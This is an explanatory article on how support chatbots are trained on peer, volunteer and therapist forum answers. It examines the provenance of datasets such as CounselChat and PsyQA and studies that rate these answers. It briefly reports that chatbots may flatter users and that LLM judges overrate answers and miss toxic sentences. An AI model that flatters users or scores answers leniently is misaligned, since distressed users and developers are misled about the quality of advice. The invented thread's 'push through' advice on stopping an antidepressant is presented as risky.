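# Training Support Chatbots on Peer and Amateur Advice

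## What does it mean to train a support chatbot on forum answers?

A support chatbot is a program that people write to for emotional support or advice about a personal problem. Companies market some of them for mental health, while others are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people happen to confide in. Most current ones run on a large language model. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a probabilistic model that generates language from its training data and the user's prompt, and expressly excludes intentional understanding and guaranteed factual accuracy from the definition. A language model in this role is a *support model*.

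Support chatbots are trained largely on text that people wrote, including posts about private troubles on forums and question-and-answer sites. Forum threads are practical for developers to use because they are public, plentiful and already in the form of a question with answers, whereas therapy records are confidential. Forums also leave a need unmet, since almost 35% of posts on Reddit's health forums get no reply, according to an earlier finding cited in *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

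The audience for these chatbots is large. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled American adults in February and March and found that 16% had used an AI tool for information or advice about their mental health in the past year.

### One question and three replies

Suppose a woman posts this on a mental-health forum late one evening: "I stopped my antidepressant nine days ago because I felt fine. Now I'm dizzy, I can't sleep and I cry at adverts. Is the depression coming back?" (The thread is invented.)

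The most popular reply, with 240 upvotes, reads, "Same thing happened to me when I quit. Push through, it was gone in two weeks and I never looked back." It comes from a *peer responder*, someone who answers from personal experience without professional training in the subject.

A volunteer who has taken a charity's listening course gets 12 votes for replying, "That sounds frightening, especially when you'd been feeling well. Is anybody with you tonight? What worries you most about it coming back?"

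A therapist, typing between appointments, gets 31 votes for this answer: "Therapist here, but not yours, and I don't prescribe. Stopping suddenly can do this, and it isn't the same as a relapse. Ring your prescriber tomorrow and ask about coming off gradually."

Only the peer has been through this, but the peer's advice is also the riskiest of the three, because prescribers usually try to avoid an abrupt stop and the depression may be returning. The volunteer offers company but no information. The therapist's answer is sound but limited, because the therapist doesn't know the dose, the woman's history or whether she is safe tonight. On the forum, she can read all three answers together and write back. A chatbot trained on the thread will usually give its user one answer, with no other replies to check it against.

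### Where the thread can enter a model

**Pretraining** is the long first stage, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Given the words "it was gone in two", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every *token*, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next word, "weeks", a little more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a forum thread in the style of a forum. This thread could be in the training text without anyone having chosen it for its merits. Developers filter out spam, duplicates and gibberish, but confident, well-spelled bad advice can easily pass these filters.

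**Supervised fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model to reproduce example answers. The *base model* is the general-purpose model as it stood before this step. The examples are pairs of a question and an answer, far fewer than the texts used in pretraining, and the person who wrote the answer is the *demonstrator*: someone whose written answers the developer trains the model to imitate. Call the woman's question $x$ and the words of one reply $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. The quantity that fine-tuning tries to make small, the loss, is

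$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's next word, with the question and all the earlier words of the reply before it. Take the peer's "Push through". If the model gives "through" a probability of 0.25 after "Push", that word adds 1.39 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once training has lifted the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The therapist's "gradually", at the same starting probability of 0.25, also adds 1.39. Adding up the terms gives the negative log-probability of the whole reply, so a lower loss simply means that the model has become more likely to produce that reply word for word.

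This formula contains only a question, some words and their probabilities. It has no term for whether the advice is right, whether the demonstrator was qualified, or what happened to the woman afterwards. If anything, a long reply has more influence than a short one, because it contributes more words to the sum. The quality of the advice can affect training only through which replies are chosen for the training set.

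Fine-tuning on forum answers makes their sentences more probable, including those that were true of the person who wrote them but cannot be true of the model. A peer can honestly write "Same thing happened to me" about taking a pill, but the support model can't, because it has never taken one.

Developers often rework the replies before training on them. Chandra and colleagues took Reddit threads from 2011 to 2021, removed comments that were shorter than five words or had a net score below one, and required at least three non-bot comments per post. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, merge each post's remaining comments into a single reply in a natural peer tone, and fine-tuned three smaller models on the merged text. Applied to the invented thread, this procedure might produce one paragraph that recommends both pushing through and calling the prescriber. The demonstrator is then a composite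 of several people, and a reader can no longer tell which advice came from the therapist.

**Preference learning** is training on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, compared with the model's probabilities before this training. Forum votes are an easy source of such pairs. In the invented thread, the peer's answer would rank above the therapist's by 240 votes to 31, and training on that pair would shift the model towards "push through".

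It is unclear what a vote means, because people vote to thank, to sympathise or because a reply was the first one they saw. Chandra and colleagues treat upvotes as a "weak endorsement signal". In early experiments, they found downvoted comments unreliable as examples of bad support, because the downvotes often reflected engagement rather than relevance. So they had GPT-4.1 write the worse reply in each pair, following eleven patterns of unhelpful support that include emotional invalidation and misguided positivity. The replies then differ more clearly, but mostly in how they treat the person. A kind reply with a mistake about medication could still be the preferred one.

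In **reward-based training**, the developer typically uses human comparisons or ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The support model then generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This can produce answers that no demonstrator wrote. The results depend on what the score measures, which is popularity with forum readers if the reward model was built from forum votes, or the approval of those clinicians who rated the answers if it was built from clinicians' ratings.

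Forum answers can also enter a chatbot's development through a last route that is easy to overlook, its **tests**. To find out whether training helped, developers often compare a model's answers with reference answers to questions held back from training. They may use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores other models' answers, or a program that measures similarity of meaning. When the reference answers are forum replies, a high score means that the model's answers resemble those replies.

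Chandra and colleagues held back 668 posts and used the merged Reddit replies as what they call ground truth. Their main measure splits a model's answer into single recommendations and counts how many closely match recommendations in the reference replies to similar posts. They describe it as a proxy for whether the community's coping advice survives, not as a direct measure of the quality of support. On such a measure, advice to come off the drug gradually gets no credit if no commenter on a similar post mentioned it, while "push through" may count as a match. A model trained on peer advice and tested against it can therefore improve its score without becoming safer.

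### Four kinds of demonstrator

The training formulas don't measure quality, so it matters a great deal who wrote the answers and why.

*Peers* write from lived experience, the knowledge they gained by having the condition or problem themselves. They can describe what the second week felt like and what helped at four in the morning. They also generalise from their own case, and some cases are more likely to appear on a forum than others. For example, a person for whom quitting went badly may not be there to answer.

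Forum answers can be treated as clinical advice of uneven quality, to be graded and cleaned. Chandra and colleagues lean towards another view, that a good peer answer has its own standards, namely grounding in lived experience and respect for the community's norms. The invented reply shows why neither view is enough alone. "Same thing happened to me" can help a frightened person, which a clinical grader would miss by marking it down as a poor diagnosis. But "Push through" is medical advice, and its quality doesn't depend on who gives it.

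*Trained volunteers* staff helplines and online listening services. Their training is usually short and covers how to listen, what not to promise and when to refer someone elsewhere. As a result, much of what they write is questions and reflections. A model fine-tuned on their messages will tend to ask how the user is feeling. Users often welcome this, but the model may offer little when they need a fact.

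*Professionals answering informally* have the knowledge but are not treating the person they reply to. They have not assessed the person, keep no notes and will probably never hear how things turned out. They write briefly, hedge, and send people elsewhere. Some sites check credentials, and others accept anyone who claims to be a therapist. Either way, a forum reply is a poor record of what the same person would do in a session with a client.

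*Experts writing to a specification* work for the developer and write answers that follow a guide to what a good answer must contain and avoid. A whole example conversation that they write for training is an expert-written dialogue. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a project of this type. The company wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, and more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, some by writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts. For the woman's post, a guide might require the writer to ask about suicidal thoughts, explain the difference between withdrawal and relapse, and tell her to talk to her prescriber before she changes anything else. A specification does not settle every case, and clinicians who judged whether responses in that project were desirable agreed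 with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

The four labels describe roles. The same therapist can post on a forum as an informal professional and also write to a specification, and the two texts will differ a good deal.

### Why errors matter more here

A person who asks a support chatbot for help may be in danger, so bad advice can do more harm than the financial loss caused by bad advice about a phone contract. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a survey of people who use generative AI and says that almost half of the users with severe psychological distress turn to these tools for help. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but warned that such rare events are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the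 number of weekly users above one billion. If the share has stayed the same, roughly 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

Users also have trouble judging the advice they get. On a forum, they can judge a reply partly by its spelling, the username and any objections posted underneath. A support chatbot removes these clues because it presents a peer's guess and a therapist's knowledge in the same fluent prose. Cavalera and colleagues list fluent but incorrect output among the known risks, along with automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system so heavily that their own critical judgement weakens. Users' satisfaction is not much help in judging the quality of the advice. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 92% of those who had sought mental-health advice from a chatbot called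 it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

Often nobody else looks at the chatbot's answer. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had used AI for their mental health later followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who had asked about physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. Among RAND's young users, 63% had told no one that they were asking a chatbot. Some of those who never followed up may have felt better, though the poll cannot show this. Others may have lacked access to a provider. About one in five people who used AI for any health question gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. For them, the realistic alternative to the chatbot may be the forum thread itself or no answer.

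## Who wrote the answers in the public datasets?

Finding out which kind of demonstrator a support model learned from has to start with the documentation of its training data. For many public datasets, this is a single web page called the *dataset card*, which the uploader fills in and nobody has to review. The evidence that the writers knew their subject varies a good deal, as the last column of the table shows.

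| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers | Evidence of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounselChat | 2,775 answers to 940 questions | Therapists on a public question-and-answer site | Compiler calls them licensed; names and profile links included |
| Amod's counselling set | About 3,510 pairs | Therapists, at least partly from CounselChat | Uploader's description only |
| PsyQA | 56,063 answers to 22,346 questions | Volunteers and counsellors on a Chinese platform | State certificate for 8% of answers, hired-volunteer status for 35% |
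| TalkLife (filtered) | 3.33 million interactions | Peers | None |
| RED | About 1.2 million dialogues | Reddit users | None |
| Psych8k | 8,187 pairs from 260 recordings | GPT-4, working from counsellors' sessions | Developers call the counsellors accredited |
| MentalChat16K | About 16,000 pairs | GPT-3.5 for about 60%; health coaches, in a model's paraphrase, for the rest | Coaches' role in a clinical study |
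| ChatDoctor's main set | About 100,000 exchanges | Doctors on a consultation website | The website's word |
| Stanford Human Preferences | About 385,000 pairs of comments | Reddit users | Votes only |

### CounselChat and its copies

On the website CounselChat, therapists answer questions from anonymous members of the public. Nicolas Bertagnolli turned the site into a dataset and explained why on its card at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Bertagnolli wrote that most open data came from forums like Reddit, which don't capture the language counsellors use. The card covers a copy of CounselChat from 1 April 2022 and describes the therapists as "licensed counselors in the United States". Bertagnolli doesn't explain how CounselChat checked the licences, but the dataset includes each therapist's name or speciality and a link to a profile, so readers can try to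 look a therapist up in a state licensing register. The other datasets in the table don't allow this.

CounselChat helps therapists build a reputation and meet potential clients. Because their public answers also advertise their services, they have an incentive to write well and to recommend therapy.

Two papers give different sizes for the dataset. *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums* (Welivita and Pu, 2022) reports 2,129 question-and-answer pairs, while *Advancing Conversational Psychotherapy* (2024) reports 2,775 pairs from 433 therapists. The two teams probably worked from copies of the site made at different times.

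Each question has about three answers, so researchers who want "the therapist's answer" have to pick one. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which compares therapists with language models, uses the answer with the most upvotes. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), a similar comparison, uses one chosen at random. The first study therefore compares models with the most popular answers and the second with typical ones, although both call the human side "therapists".

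*Advancing Conversational Psychotherapy* treats upvote and view counts as a way to analyse the quality of the answers, but Li and colleagues warn that upvotes are not a clinical measure. They also see the dataset's age as an advantage, because the therapists wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and their answers are very unlikely to contain chatbot text. The same can't be assumed of forum answers written today.

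Developers can also get these answers second-hand. An uploader named Amod published a dataset called *mental_health_counseling_conversations*, which has about 3,510 rows and 4,500 downloads according to a Hugging Face listing. One version of its card cites Bertagnolli's article on CounselChat, but Amod attributes the material to two online counselling platforms without naming them. The dataset has over 700 more rows than the largest count of CounselChat. The extra rows could come from a second platform or from duplicates.

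Amod credits the answers to "qualified psychologists" in the dataset's card, which the Chinese AI site ATYUN reproduces as *Amod/mental_health_counseling_conversations*. In the United States, counsellors and psychologists hold different licences, and counsellors usually have a master's degree while psychologists have a doctorate. Some of CounselChat's therapists may well be psychologists, but nothing on Bertagnolli's card supports calling them all psychologists.

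Amod also cut each record down to the question and the response, removing the therapist's name, the profile link, the topic and the votes. Amod describes the result as anonymised, whereas Bertagnolli states that the original is not. Removing the names gives the therapists some privacy, though they had posted under their own names to attract clients. It also removes the only means of checking who they were. A developer who wants to drop the weaker answers can't sort them by author or votes.

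The description of the writers changes again in further copies made from that copy. On the data-sharing site Kaggle, *NLP Mental Health Conversations* describes them as "experienced psychologists", while *Amod Mental Health Counseling Conversations* goes back to "mental health counselors". Neither adds any information about the writers.

The licences also change from one copy to the next. Bertagnolli released CounselChat under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Hugging Face's *Amod/mental_health_counseling_conversations* lists OpenRAIL, a type of licence that forbids certain harmful uses. The first of the Kaggle copies carries CC0, which gives up all rights and places a work in the public domain. Another upload of CounselChat, Hugging Face's *counselchat*, has a card that contains only a licence line. Uploaders can only give away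 rights they hold. Unless CounselChat's terms provided otherwise, the therapists kept the copyright in their answers, so someone else's CC0 label doesn't place those answers in the public domain.

The missing history causes practical problems. One person fine-tuning Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, found no paper or detailed documentation for a counselling dataset of this kind and asked for help in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Mentail health counseling*.

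### PsyQA's volunteers and counsellors

*PsyQA* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a larger dataset and is more open about who answered. The data come from the Q&A column of Yixinli, a Chinese mental-health platform with about 22 million users and more than six hundred professional counsellors. The paper describes the answers as mostly the work of experienced, well-trained volunteers or professional counsellors.

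Sun and colleagues' own figures give weaker support than that. Holders of a state counselling certificate wrote 8% of the answers, and volunteers hired by Yixinli wrote 35%. Even if the two groups don't overlap, they wrote only 43% of the answers. At least 57%, or about 32,000 answers, came from people whose training Sun and colleagues don't describe. They report that the responders had answered more than 250 questions each on average, which is evidence of practice but not of training.

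*ChatCounselor* (2023), which introduces a rival dataset, errs in the other direction by dismissing data like PsyQA as the product of online forums whose participants lack a professional background in counselling. The 8% with state certificates disprove this as a blanket claim. According to the published figures, a minority of PsyQA's answers come from people with documented training or a formal volunteer role.

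The cleaning also shaped what a model can learn from PsyQA. Yixinli's staff had already blocked unsafe content. Sun and colleagues then removed personal information, links, emojis and advertisements, and filtered out questions about the news or the meaning of psychological terms. They kept only answers of more than 100 words, so a model that imitates PsyQA will tend to write at length. The length rule would have excluded the volunteer's, the peer's and the therapist's replies in the invented thread about antidepressants.

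Some of the answers appear to differ from ordinary peer stories. Nine trained workers labelled the support strategies in the highest-voted answers to 4,012 of the questions. Of the 26,707 passages they marked, 9,393 interpreted the person's problem and 7,777 gave direct guidance, but only 728, fewer than 3%, disclosed something about the writer. The unidentified writers may therefore write more like counsellors than their missing credentials would suggest. But the workers saw only the most popular answers, and Yixinli's guidelines for responders could lead people with little training to write in the same style.

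### Peers on TalkLife and Reddit

TalkLife is an online peer-support platform where people post about their troubles and other users reply. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) began with the platform's records from May 2012 to June 2020: 10.9 million posts and 26.9 million replies from 642,000 users. Much of this was everyday social chat, such as Mother's Day greetings. The researchers labelled about 3,000 posts by hand as being about mental health or not, trained a classifier on them and ran it on the rest. The classifier, which was about 85% accurate, selected 1.48 million posts with 3.33 million interactions.

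Nobody needs a credential to reply on TalkLife, and the dataset doesn't present its responders as having one. It labels the replies as messages from other people who use the platform, which is adequate for someone who values peer text as a different kind of help. For that person, the relevant qualification would be lived experience of the problem in the post, and the label doesn't show whether a given responder had it.

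Sharma and colleagues obtained the data under licence from TalkLife, with the company's consent, and removed user identifiers. A user who accepts a platform's terms has agreed to much less than a patient who signs a consent form for a particular study. Working with mental health professionals, the researchers also removed posts that matched a list of unsafe expressions, such as "commit suicide". This filter makes a model less likely to learn a dangerous reply, but it also removes many examples of peers responding to someone in serious danger, and it misses posts that describe the same intention in other words.

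Researchers can collect text from Reddit's public pages without an agreement with the platform. Welivita and Pu gathered about 1.2 million two-person dialogues from eight Reddit communities, including ones for depression and suicidal thoughts, and named the dataset RED, for Reddit Emotional Distress. It has no information on the writers' training. The dialogues average 2.66 turns. Welivita and Pu removed profanity from the replies, which makes the text safer to imitate but a little less like what peers write.

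Some Reddit users declare their profession in a *flair*, a short tag beside their username. Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums*, took flairs such as "Psychiatrist" and "LPC" (licensed professional counselor) from a Reddit community for therapists. Only licensed providers are allowed to post there, and the moderators may ask for proof if they suspect an impostor. The researchers then looked up what these people had written in 77 support communities, where they found 283 professionals and 56,701 peers.

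"Peer" in this dataset means anyone without one of those flairs, including a psychiatrist who never set one and a teenager passing on something from a video.

Lahnala and colleagues also tested whether a program could tell the groups apart by their words. Given equal numbers of comments from professionals and peers, their best classifier was right 70.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The writing does differ, then, but not by enough to restore a label that somebody has deleted. In the threads they collected, professionals wrote 9,685 of 102,383 comments, or about 9%. Suppose the classifier is right 70.8% of the time for both groups. It would then correctly flag about 6,860 comments by professionals and wrongly flag about 27,070 by peers:

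$$\frac{6{,}860}{6{,}860 + 27{,}070} \approx 0.20$$

Only one in five of the comments the classifier labelled as professional would come from a professional. All the comments tested came from threads where a professional had replied directly, so the share would be even lower across Reddit as a whole. Newer language models might do better, but the rarity of professionals would make the task hard for them too.

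### Counselling sessions that a model rewrote

The ChatCounselor developers built Psych8k to address the credentials problem. They collected 260 recordings of English-language counselling sessions, each about an hour long, from accredited counsellors with extensive experience. They transcribed the sessions, removed identifying details and divided the text into stretches of ten exchanges. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, summarised each stretch and wrote questions and answers from it, producing 8,187 pairs, or about 31 per recording.

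The developers present Psych8k as "exclusively generated by licensed psychological counselors". The counsellors conducted the sessions, but GPT-4 chose what to keep and wrote the sentences. GPT-4 was instructed to favour interactive moments, such as questions to the client, so the proportion of questions to advice partly reflects the prompt. Raw transcripts, full of half-sentences and murmurs, would have been hard to train on. But a model trained on Psych8k learns to imitate GPT-4's condensed version of a counsellor, much as a model trained on Chandra and colleagues' merged Reddit replies learns to imitate a group of peers as GPT-4.1 combined them.

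MentalChat16K combines two kinds of text. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, generated about 9,800 of the question-and-answer pairs. A small open model produced the other 6,300 or so by paraphrasing sessions between behavioural health coaches and people caring for someone in palliative or hospice care. The coaches had a defined role in a clinical study, but they were not psychotherapists treating patients.

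Once the two parts are in one file, a developer who wants to train only on the real sessions may be unable to separate them. A copy on Hugging Face has three columns: an instruction to act as a counselling assistant, a question and an answer. None of them shows whether a row is synthetic or interview-based. In one row, someone caring for a mother with Alzheimer's complains that their siblings keep calling for favours. This could be a paraphrase of a real carer's words or a question generated by GPT-3.5.

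SmileChat is a Chinese dataset in which ChatGPT expanded single answers from PsyQA into longer conversations. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2023) used it to train a support model in *PsyChat*, labelling each of the helper's turns "Counselor". ChatGPT supplied most of the wording, and the original writer may have been a certified counsellor, a hired volunteer or one of the unidentified majority. SmileChat provided 310,087 training examples, compared with 15,850 from a set of real counselling conversations. Qiu and colleagues trained on the real conversations last, to bring the model closer to actual practice.

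### Medical and legal advice

Developers of medical chatbots have used similar material. ChatDoctor, a model from 2023, was trained on what *ChatCounselor* describes as physician-patient conversations from online consultation websites. Its main training set contains about 100,000 exchanges from one such site, HealthCareMagic. The developers removed the names of doctors and patients and corrected the grammar automatically. Users of the data have to trust the website that the people answering were doctors, and they can't find out whether a dermatologist or a surgeon answered a question about a child's rash. The grammar correction also makes a hurried answer look as careful as any other. HuatuoGPT, a Chinese medical model, was trained on real answers by doctors mixed with text from another language model.

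The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities, including one for legal advice and one where people ask doctors questions. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the preferred comment is the one that scored higher despite appearing later. This rule offsets the extra time that earlier comments have to collect votes, but it does not correct for voters who don't know the law.

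In the medical community, moderators verify physicians and give them a flair. The dataset stores the text, time and score of each comment, but not the flair. A layperson's comment can therefore rank above a verified doctor's in a pair, and the training data does not show which writer is the doctor, although readers on Reddit can see the flair.

### Consent and the shortage of real therapy

Qiu and colleagues explain that privacy concerns push researchers away from sessions with qualified therapists and towards public websites, paid crowd workers and synthetic text. *PsyDial* (Qiu and Lan, 2025) also cites privacy as the reason long-term conversations between clients and counsellors are hard to obtain. Removing names solves only part of the problem, because a client's job, divorce and hospital stay can still identify them to anyone who knows them. The sessions may also contain details about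 other people, such as a former spouse, who never consented to their use.

People who post on a public forum have accepted that strangers will read their posts, but not necessarily that a company will train a product on what they wrote during a very hard time. Researchers generally treat public text as available, and the law may too, but the woman in the invented thread wrote her post to get help with her medication.

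Those who hold records of real counselling sessions release them cautiously, if at all. Researchers who want Xinling, the real conversations that Qiu and colleagues used, must sign a data agreement. Sun and colleagues call the records of Crisis Text Line, an American crisis service that works by text message, the best counselling dataset up to then, but say the public cannot access them. Role-play is one way around this problem. In Qi, Kaneko and colleagues' *KokoroChat*, trained counsellors in Japan play both counsellor and client. The helper's expertise is real and no client's privacy is at stake, but the client's distress is acted, and a counsellor playing a client may be unusually easy to help.

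In *Why AI Can't Replicate Psychotherapy*, the psychologist Jonathan Shedler argues that no expert psychotherapist would let anyone upload recorded sessions to a database, even with the patient's permission, because doing so would change the therapy itself. This is too strong as a prediction, since the ChatCounselor developers obtained 260 recordings from accredited counsellors. Shedler could reply that those counsellors were not experts in the sense he meant, or that what they recorded was no longer real therapy. He does identify a likely bias, because therapists and clients who agree to recording may differ from those who refuse, and both may be more guarded when they know that others will study the session.

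Some therapy companies, by contrast, already have the text of therapy conversations. In Hepburn's interview *What’s Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, the investigative reporter Annie Gilbertson explains that patients of the telehealth company Talkspace mainly communicate with their therapists by text message, which leaves written logs of their therapy. The interview also discusses using therapy messages to train chatbots. A company with such logs can know which therapist wrote each message and what licence they hold, so its training data could have better labels than any public dataset, although outside researchers would be unable to check them.

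## How good are the answers that peers and professionals post online?

A therapist's licence doesn't guarantee that the answers they write for strangers online are good. To build CounselBench, Li and colleagues asked mental health professionals to rate therapists' answers from CounselChat alongside answers from language models, without telling them who had written each one. The therapists' answers came last on every measure.

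### Therapists' posts, rated by other professionals

The researchers chose 100 questions, five from each of 20 topics such as depression, parenting and grief. For each question they took the most upvoted therapist answer of 250 words or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3, all now old models, answered the same questions within the same limit. The researchers told the models to write as a professional therapist giving support online and to assume that there would be no further exchange.

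The researchers hired 100 practitioners through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to rate the answers. Licensed counsellors and clinical social workers were the largest groups, and eleven of the raters were still in training or under supervision. The researchers confirmed credentials by licence number in 34 cases and through online profiles or directories in the rest. Each practitioner rated four answers to each of five questions, in random order. Every answer received five ratings, for a total of 2,000 ratings.

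| Who wrote the answer | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factually correct (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists on CounselChat | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |

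On the overall scale, 2 means below average and 3 means acceptable, so the typical therapist's answer fell just short of acceptable. The therapists were about as empathetic as Gemini, and the differences in specificity between them and Gemini and GPT-4 could be due to chance. They did clearly worse on toxicity, which the researchers defined broadly to include dismissive or stigmatising language, and they also scored lower on factual accuracy. When raters gave a therapist's answer a 1 or 2 overall, 46.7% of their comments were about generalisations or assumptions made without enough context, and 36.1% were about an inappropriate tone.

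The five raters of each answer mostly agreed on its scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less about which sentences were at fault. Raters marked 225 sentences in the therapists' answers as toxic, but two or more raters agreed on only 82 of them (36%). In Llama's answers, they marked 101 sentences, and two or more agreed on only 5 (5%).

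The 17% for medical advice is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues asked whether an answer contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. CounselChat's therapists are licensed, so raters might not have flagged some of these passages had they known who wrote them. But the therapists had never assessed the people they were advising, and most therapists in the United States can't prescribe. The raters also disagreed about what counted as such advice. On 64 answers that practitioners at every level of experience had judged, those with one to three years flagged 19% and those with five to ten years flagged 2%.

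### Credentials and votes as signs of quality

The raters and the writers came largely from the same professions, so the low scores can't be explained by outsiders applying a different standard. A licence seems to be weak evidence that a forum answer is good. CounselBench includes no answers from peers, so it doesn't show that licensed therapists write worse answers than other people who post. A competent therapist might also write a poor post because the work is unpaid, the therapist may be in a hurry, and the post is partly an advertisement. Li and colleagues removed the therapists' contact details, which also removed any direct invitation to get in touch. Their word limit excluded longer and possibly more careful answers, even when these had more votes.

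The therapists' answers in CounselBench were the most popular of the short ones, but professionals still rated them below acceptable on average, so high votes don't guarantee quality. Votes might still separate poor answers from worse ones. CounselBench rated only one therapist's answer per question, so it doesn't show how the less popular answers would have scored.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* selects therapists' answers at random instead of by votes. In that study, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to 90 CounselChat questions. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups preferred the models' answers, which they found clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists also found the models' answers more professionally acceptable, although with so few therapists, many of the differences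 would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction.

The researchers in this study set no word limit, so the models' answers were much longer, and raters may have preferred them for their length. The researchers also checked beforehand that no answer contained harmful content, so the ratings can't show how often therapists or models give dangerous advice, which is what a developer choosing training data would most like to know.

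### Difficult questions for models, and models as judges

Llama's answers scored high but weren't necessarily safe, since raters flagged them for medical advice almost as often as they flagged the therapists' answers. To look for such weaknesses directly, Li and colleagues rehired ten of the practitioners to write 120 questions, 20 meant to provoke each of six faults: naming a medication, suggesting a therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, sounding apathetic and making unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered the questions, and five other practitioners divided the 1,080 answers among themselves and checked each one for the fault its question targeted.

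GPT-5, the newest of the nine models, named a medication in 47% of its answers to the medication questions, while no other model exceeded 10%. It suggested a therapy technique in 85% of the relevant answers, compared with 65% for the next-highest model. But it made unsupported assumptions less often than any other model (15%), and it sounded apathetic in 15% of cases, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5. Each percentage is based on about 20 answers. The practitioners wrote the questions to provoke problematic answers, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and nobody asked therapists the same questions.

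The first two faults may not always be faults. One of the practitioners' examples was a GPT-4 answer to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It described a class of antidepressants as often the first-line medication for the condition, then recommended seeing a professional. The description is accurate, and someone who had never heard of the treatment might be glad to know about it. One practitioner objected that therapists try not to suggest medication to their clients. That is a sensible rule for therapists, but it isn't obvious that a general information service should follow it.

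Li and colleagues also tried to improve the models by showing them good answers. They searched the 400 rated answers for ones that all five raters had marked high for empathy, specificity and accuracy and low for toxicity, but found none. When they required only four raters to agree, they found nine. They added three of these to the models' instructions and asked the adversarial questions again, but most of the faults persisted. However, this time they used GPT-4.1 to check for faults, and its judgments had matched the practitioners' only 64% of the time.

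That weakness affects a good deal of research on support models, because many developers rely on LLM judges. Li and colleagues gave nine models the same rating form as the practitioners, and these judges gave nearly every answer the lowest possible toxicity score. Of the 82 sentences in therapists' answers that at least two practitioners had called toxic, no judge found more than two (2.4%). On the adversarial questions, the best judge had an F1 score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real faults found with the share of flags that were correct.

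The LLM judges overrated therapists even more than they overrated models, though the researchers emphasise the overrating of models. On average, the nine judges' overall scores were higher than the practitioners' by about 1.4 points for therapists' answers, 1.1 for Gemini's, 0.8 for GPT-4's and 0.4 for Llama's. Llama's score had less room to rise because the scale stops at 5. Even so, a developer who used one of these judges to filter CounselChat would probably keep many answers that practitioners would reject. GPT-5 was the harshest judge and the closest to the practitioners, giving the therapists 3.17 compared with the practitioners' 2.60.

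Li and colleagues also report that all nine judges ranked Gemini above GPT-4, while the practitioners ranked it below. The disagreement is minor, because the practitioners' averages for the two models were effectively tied, at 3.26 and 3.28, and both groups ranked Llama first.

### How empathetic are peers?

Peers make no claim to clinical knowledge, so researchers have mostly measured whether their replies are empathetic. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, devised a measure called EPITOME for this purpose. It scores a reply on three things:

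- *Emotional reactions* are expressions of warmth or concern. "Everything will be fine" is a weak one, and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one.
- *Interpretations* show an understanding of what the person is going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak. Naming the feeling ("This must be terrifying") is strong, and so is describing a similar experience of one's own.
- *Explorations* are questions about what the person has left unsaid. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

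Each of the three components scores 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, so a reply's total ranges from 0 to 6. A reply that contains only advice or only information scores 0.

EPITOME was not designed to measure safety, and in the invented thread about antidepressants, the safest reply gets the lowest score. The therapist explains withdrawal and tells the woman to ring her prescriber, which earns 0 points. The peer's "Same thing happened to me" could earn 2. The volunteer names her fear and asks whether anybody is with her, which earns about 4.

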